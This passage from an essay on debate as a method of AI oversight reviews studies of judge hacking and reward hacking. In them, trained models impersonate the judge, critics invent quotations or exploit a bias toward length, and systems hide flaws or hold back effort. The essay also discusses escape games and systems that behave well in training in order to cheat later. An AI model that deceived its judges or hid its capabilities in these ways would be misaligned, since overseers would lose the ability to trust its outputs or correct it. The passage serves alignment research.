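Judges could work in parallel, as in a jury, or in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well such a chain would work as the gap in ability grows.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. In debate, the judge was the overseer. In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a secret killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it. In Wargames, a simulated AI tried to escape from a company while a monitor tried to stop it. Each model got one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote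 on which model's answer is better.

On three of the four sets of debate questions, stronger models were better judges, while the debaters' strength made little difference. The result for debaters is encouraging, and it makes sense if a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. On the fourth set, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference. Each set had only 20 questions.

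The researchers then estimated the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player making random moves almost never wins. Success generally falls as the capability gap grows, and in debate it levels off at about 50%. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

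Whether a longer chain of oversight helps depends on how well the overseer does against an equally capable opponent. Suppose it wins ten times out of eleven, and each Elo point of general ability is worth one Elo point in the game. Against a system 400 points stronger, it wins 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time with two steps, 56% with three and 52% with four. If the overseer only breaks even against an equal, adding a second step lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

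These calculations treat the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or shrink. If the first judge in a chain wrongly accepts that supersonic passenger flight never worked, it may train the next judge to make the same mistake.

### Which errors another vote removes

| Why the judge is wrong | Effect of more votes from similar judges | What might help more |
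|---|---|---|
| It misread a sentence by chance | The error shrinks | More votes are enough |
| It can't follow the argument and guesses | The majority stays at 50% | A smaller or clearer final question |
| It favours the second speaker | The second speaker wins more reliably | Holding the debate in both orders |
| It shares a false belief with most judges | The majority is wrong more often | Judges without that belief, or evidence they can check |
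| A debater has found a trick that works on it | The panel agrees on the wrong answer | Judges who fail in different ways, or a veto for the opponent |

Before paying for a large jury, a developer can get a rough idea of whether it will help by having one judge read the same transcript ten times. If the verdicts differ, some of the judge's errors are random and more votes should help. If all ten verdicts are the same, another ninety from that judge will add almost nothing, and the money is better spent on swapping the speaking order, trying a different kind of judge, or hiring an expert who can check whether the verdict was right.

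## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Adding judges helps little against a debater that has learned which mistakes the judges share, and a debater would learn this through training. None of the debate experiments described so far trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The debaters were people, a search program, or existing models that at most picked the most convincing of several drafts. The results show which errors judges already make, but Premise 4 also requires those errors to stay harmless after debaters have had many thousands of chances to find them.

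### Why a good average doesn't protect a judge

A judge's accuracy depends on which arguments it reads, and training changes those arguments. Suppose a model writes solutions to mathematics problems. At first 60% are right, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but contain a phrase that fools the judge. The judge approves 90% of the right solutions, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 99% of the wrong ones with the phrase, so its verdicts are correct 84% of the time. Now suppose each round of training scales each type's share of the solutions in proportion to how often the judge approves that type.

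| Rounds of training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions with the phrase | Solutions the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 18% | 92% |
| 50 | 20% | 80% | 97% |

Training works well at first, because the judge rejects ordinary mistakes. Once those are gone, using the phrase wins slightly more often than being right, so the debaters gradually come to use it instead. A developer who doesn't know the right answers sees only the last column, which keeps improving. This is called judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward.

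An opposing critic could stop training from favoring a phrase that makes wrong solutions look right. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject one in seven solutions containing the phrase, the judge would approve only 85% of them, a lower rate than for right solutions, and training would remove the solutions with the phrase. But the critic is learning from the same judge, and it may discover a phrase that makes right solutions look wrong.

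The details of training on verdicts vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The model writes several versions of a statement from the same point in a debate.
2. Copies of the model finish the debate from each version.
3. The judge scores each finished debate.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions that scored well and less likely to write the others.
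5. The adjusted model plays both sides in the next batch of debates.

Training debaters to win doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer, so the method might work on questions that no supervisor can answer. But without a right answer to check against, nothing in the procedure corrects the judge's mistakes.

### Debaters that learned to quote

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, further trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

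Each debater gave two speeches. At each turn the researchers sampled two alternative speeches, played out the rest of the debate from both, and averaged the judge's final confidence in that debater's side. If the averages were r₀ and r₁, they trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

For example, if the judge was 70% confident on average after the first speech and 50% confident after the second, the target was about 80%. The model learned a stronger preference when the difference in confidence was bigger.

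By the end of training, the model was winning 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the initial model did. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

During training, the debater came to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted less and repeated itself, with 98% of the quoted material in its second speech coming from its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently, some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge used in training.

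The debaters showed little sign of winning by refuting each other. In one comparison, the judge read speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who had never seen each other's arguments. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after debates. It did just as well when each debater gave a single speech and neither could reply. The experiment therefore supports the premise that rivals bring out the facts, but provides little evidence about whether they can expose flaws in each other's arguments.

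The experiment was also a weak test of judge hacking, because debaters who can quote the story have an easy, honest way to win. The training method also discouraged the model from changing much from its original version.

### A weaker judge of mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed both of these advantages. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style mathematics. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and never updated it. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

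In this proposer-critic debate, Alice wrote a solution and Bob, played by the same model, criticised it. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. During debate training, the researchers used the right answers only for measurement. For comparison, they also trained Alice without a critic, and trained her with the right answers as the reward.

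| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. That is only 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued while her reward kept rising, much as in the example with the phrase. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. A method that holds its gains is more useful than one that does well briefly, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

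To follow the judge's performance, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones it rejects. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 solutions out of 100 are right. A judge who approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a coefficient of 0.58. A judge who approves 74 right and 23 wrong ones still has an accuracy of 76%, but its coefficient is only 0.17, because it approves almost everything. In the experiment the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

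When nobody opposed her, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, writing in an authoritative tone, and sometimes declaring the problem flawed. About 90% of her solutions included the impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the same hacking behaviour.

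Several features of the experiment call for caution. The researchers report a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the version without a critic three times, debate four times with varying settings, and the version with right answers once. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both differences may have slowed Alice's learning and so delayed cheating. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, since matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy stayed high after that.

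### How the critic took over

In early runs without a word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length, and his criticisms grew longer until he won almost every debate. The final experiments limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for going over. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them. They also regret the word limit, because 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

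The limit didn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. His reward depended only on whether Alice lost, and it overrode his instructions. Some of his objections pointed to steps she had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these won him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

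Bob behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. He began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and claim falsely that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply clearly helped the weakened judge, which held up best with a reply, less well with only a criticism, and worst with no critic. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with a criticism alone. A reply added nothing with the stronger judge.

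That result fills a gap left by Elasky and colleagues' study, in which the critics seldom made false accusations that a rebuttal could answer. A right of reply matters when the critic makes a false accusation that the judge can't detect alone. Alice's replies weren't exemplary, though, because she learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own.

Bob's failings don't seem to come from ignorance. In a separate test, the researchers used the right answers to train him to say whether a solution was correct, and he learned this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues' condition that a useful critic must classify answers better than the judge may therefore not be enough. The critic also has to be able to persuade the judge, and this judge may have changed its verdict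 too rarely or too unpredictably for Bob to learn what an effective honest criticism looks like.

### Two experiments with different critics

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with more worrying results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections, so judge hacking got worse during training.

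Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose because the problems were too easy. Qwen3-30B, the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment, could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess most solutions. Wells and colleagues had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to leave it something to learn. Easy problems might encourage a critic to invent mistakes, since it can win fewer debates by reporting real ones. If Alice is right 95% of the time and Bob reports only real mistakes, he can expect to win about 5% of debates before a competent judge, compared with about 30% if she is right 70% of the time.

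But this can't be the full explanation. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, the critic took over on hard problems before they introduced word limits, and Bob started bluffing again when they weakened the judge. Length limits and the judge's ability to check a criticism probably matter at least as much. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

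The proposer, Alice, can keep improving even while the critic, Bob, is fooling the judge, because training compares her attempts with one another. Suppose Bob's false objections are so effective that the judge approves only 10% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. Alice's average reward would still be ten times higher for right solutions than for wrong ones, so she would learn to produce right solutions. But because the judge would reject most right solutions, its verdicts wouldn't reliably show whether a particular solution was correct.

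If the developer only wants to train Alice, hacking by Alice is more dangerous than hacking by Bob, because a trick that gets her wrong solutions approved trains her to be wrong. If Bob finds a trick that gets both right and wrong solutions rejected, it mostly wastes training as long as it works at least slightly better on wrong solutions, but Alice learns nothing if it works equally well on both.

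It is also unsettled whether Bob needs to train. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that approximated training by choosing the best of many outputs. Rounds of criticism raised accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little. Choosing among outputs is weaker optimisation than training, so a fixed critic might cope when Alice's outputs are only selected but fail when Alice is trained.

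### When nobody objects

The results without a critic would matter less if a slightly better judge could resist on its own. Zhou tested this by having Qwen3-4B, a small model, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to produce more of the answers it approved, using a format that suppressed its reasoning to keep the answers poor. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

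The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other judges. A panel of three models from different companies, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel raised the figure to 73%. A larger model that had no part in the training was also fooled more often.

Judge hacking was much milder when the model made fewer mistakes. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is 84% accurate can create a gap of at most 16 points. When Zhou let the model reason normally, it reached that accuracy and the gap was about 9 points. Hacking also isn't inevitable. When a Gemma model went through the same process five times, three of the runs ended in judge hacking.

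Changing the order of the judge's work helped most. Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped. It still approved 72% of wrong answers, apparently because it drifted towards the answer in front of it. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it approved 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the model from learning to deceive the judge, but didn't make it more accurate at mathematics.

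This method is limited because the judge must be able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was much stronger than the model it was judging. On programming problems, where Zhou picked the best of 16 candidates instead of training, committing first reduced the gap between approval and accuracy from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It slightly increased the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

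A weaker judge can't use this method on the original question, but might be able to use it on the small question at the end of a debate. In the holiday example, the judge could read the passport office's notice and write down whether it covers in-person applications before hearing what Alice and Bob say it means. That would protect against a clever misreading, but only if the notice is simple enough for the judge to understand alone. None of these studies has tested using the method this way.

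Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that judge hacking may depend more on the judge's own quality than on how far the model outclasses the judge. Wang trained two small models against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The better a judge was at scoring right answers above wrong ones at the start, the smaller the share of wrong answers that eventually fooled it (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger size advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner because it was the weaker judge in absolute terms.

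Wang can't formally separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations. In all but one of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about overseeing a much stronger system. It does show that a deception can be ordinary and still succeed. One solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31, and the best judge in the study approved it. A critic could have pointed out in one line that the total was 41.

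### Learning what the judge will accept

Most theorems about debate assume players who already know which arguments will win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters who start without that knowledge can learn it from verdicts. In each round of their model, Alice proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The paper measures performance by how often Alice proposes a wrong answer.

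The first difficulty concerns Bob's objective. Suppose that Alice can cite either of two documents. If she cites the decisive one, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says. If she cites the other, the judge believes Bob. Now suppose that Alice starts by giving the wrong answer and citing the other document, and Bob agrees with her. The judge rules in her favour, so she has no reason to change and repeats the mistake forever. If she picks her initial answer and document at random, this happens one time in four.

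Bob may agree with Alice, even though he loses by doing so, if he prepares only for the worst case. In that case Alice always has an unanswerable argument, so every strategy loses equally and agreeing is as good as any other. Lechner and colleagues fix this by scoring Bob only on the rounds he could have won. He then does best by always contradicting Alice, and she loses 1.5 rounds on average before settling on the truth. She gives a wrong answer in only some of those rounds, because she also loses when she cites the wrong document for the right answer.

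Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which, even with this better objective, opposed debaters may keep giving wrong answers in half of all rounds, however long they train, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. When they cooperate, Bob raises the objections that will teach them most about the judge, rather than those most likely to beat Alice. The researchers suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But this approach depends on both debaters trying to find the truth. A developer who can't check the answers can't reward them for finding it, and if the developer rewards them for agreeing with the judge, they may cooperate to fool the judge.

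Their result about unreliable judges is more troubling for premise 4. In ordinary supervised learning, a few wrong labels do limited harm. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a good algorithm's error rate eventually approaches 1%. In debate, wrong verdicts can do more harm. If the best debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge instead gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases every learning method makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. With d = 10 and 1% of verdicts wrong, the error rate could be of the order of 10%, however long training lasts. Debaters are more vulnerable because they learn only who won each exchange and have to infer the answer from that.

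The researchers built these worst cases to show what can go wrong. The mathematics judge gave many wrong verdicts and Alice still improved, so judging errors can do far less harm in real training. But the theory shows that a judge who rarely errs can still produce a system that errs more often.

### What a good verdict would establish

Suppose that a debate-trained system keeps winning and turns out to be right whenever anyone can check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else would have to be true before its developer could call it safe. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

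1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the share of wrong answers from rising past a set limit.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many wrong answers.

The mathematics experiment offers some support for the first claim, because the players stopped improving and showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies. This doesn't prove that they had reached the best possible play, since both may have settled into habits that neither had reason to change. The final accuracy of about 75% also leaves much more than a small share of errors, although on hard problems many of those errors may reflect a lack of ability.

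The second claim depends on the judge and on the debate's rules. The safety case sketch argues that random errors by human judges should average out during training, so the danger lies in systematic ones. Its writers expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also worry that some truths, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, can't be broken into steps that a judge could check. They prefer the format in which Bob puts odds on Alice's subclaims to guard against obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on that format, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

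Even if the second claim held, it would cover only what the agent says in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, has long argued that rewarding a system for an outcome doesn't determine what the system comes to want. This is a serious objection to debate, because a system that wants to tell the truth and a system that wants something else, but understands that it is in training, could give identical answers and win identical verdicts. The second would behave differently only when it expected to get away with it. Making the debate fairer or the judge more accurate wouldn't separate them, because the judge sees only the arguments. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, since they get better at recognising when it is safe to cheat. If the two debaters are copies that want the same thing, they may even both benefit from leaving something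 unsaid.

Kenton and colleagues tried a mild version of this problem. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. At first she obeyed, sometimes giving herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about a fifth of the training she was ignoring the instruction, and she later reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This shows that training on verdicts can overcome a goal that lowers the system's reward. But a system that wins honestly now in order to cheat later loses no reward in training, so training on verdicts does not push it to change.

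The safety case, which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, answers this better than it might seem to, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agent wants. It assumes that the agent may be as hostile as its training allows and that every remaining wrong answer does the worst damage possible, then limits that damage. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a report, and the developer resets the machines. The developer uses the report only if it survives several separate debates. Debate also continues to check the agent's actions during use, and the results feed into further training. An agent that starts to cheat after training would therefore face the same opponent as before, and would have to cheat undetected many times to do serious harm.

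This reply works only where a few errors are tolerable. A single report that persuaded a company to trust a flawed successor could do lasting damage, and the sketch offers only early ideas for cases where one error is too many. According to the sketch, nobody could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Irving also does not treat the research as a reason to press ahead, and answered "Now" when 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, asked in a 2026 interview when the right time to slow down would be.

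The dispute depends largely on whether a developer can tell that a system is really trying to win. A debater could hide a good counterargument by never using it, so that training never reinforced it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and the safety case needs a guarantee against it that nobody yet knows how to give. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a stronger defence. But Bob is usually a copy of the same model, so he may be holding back as well.
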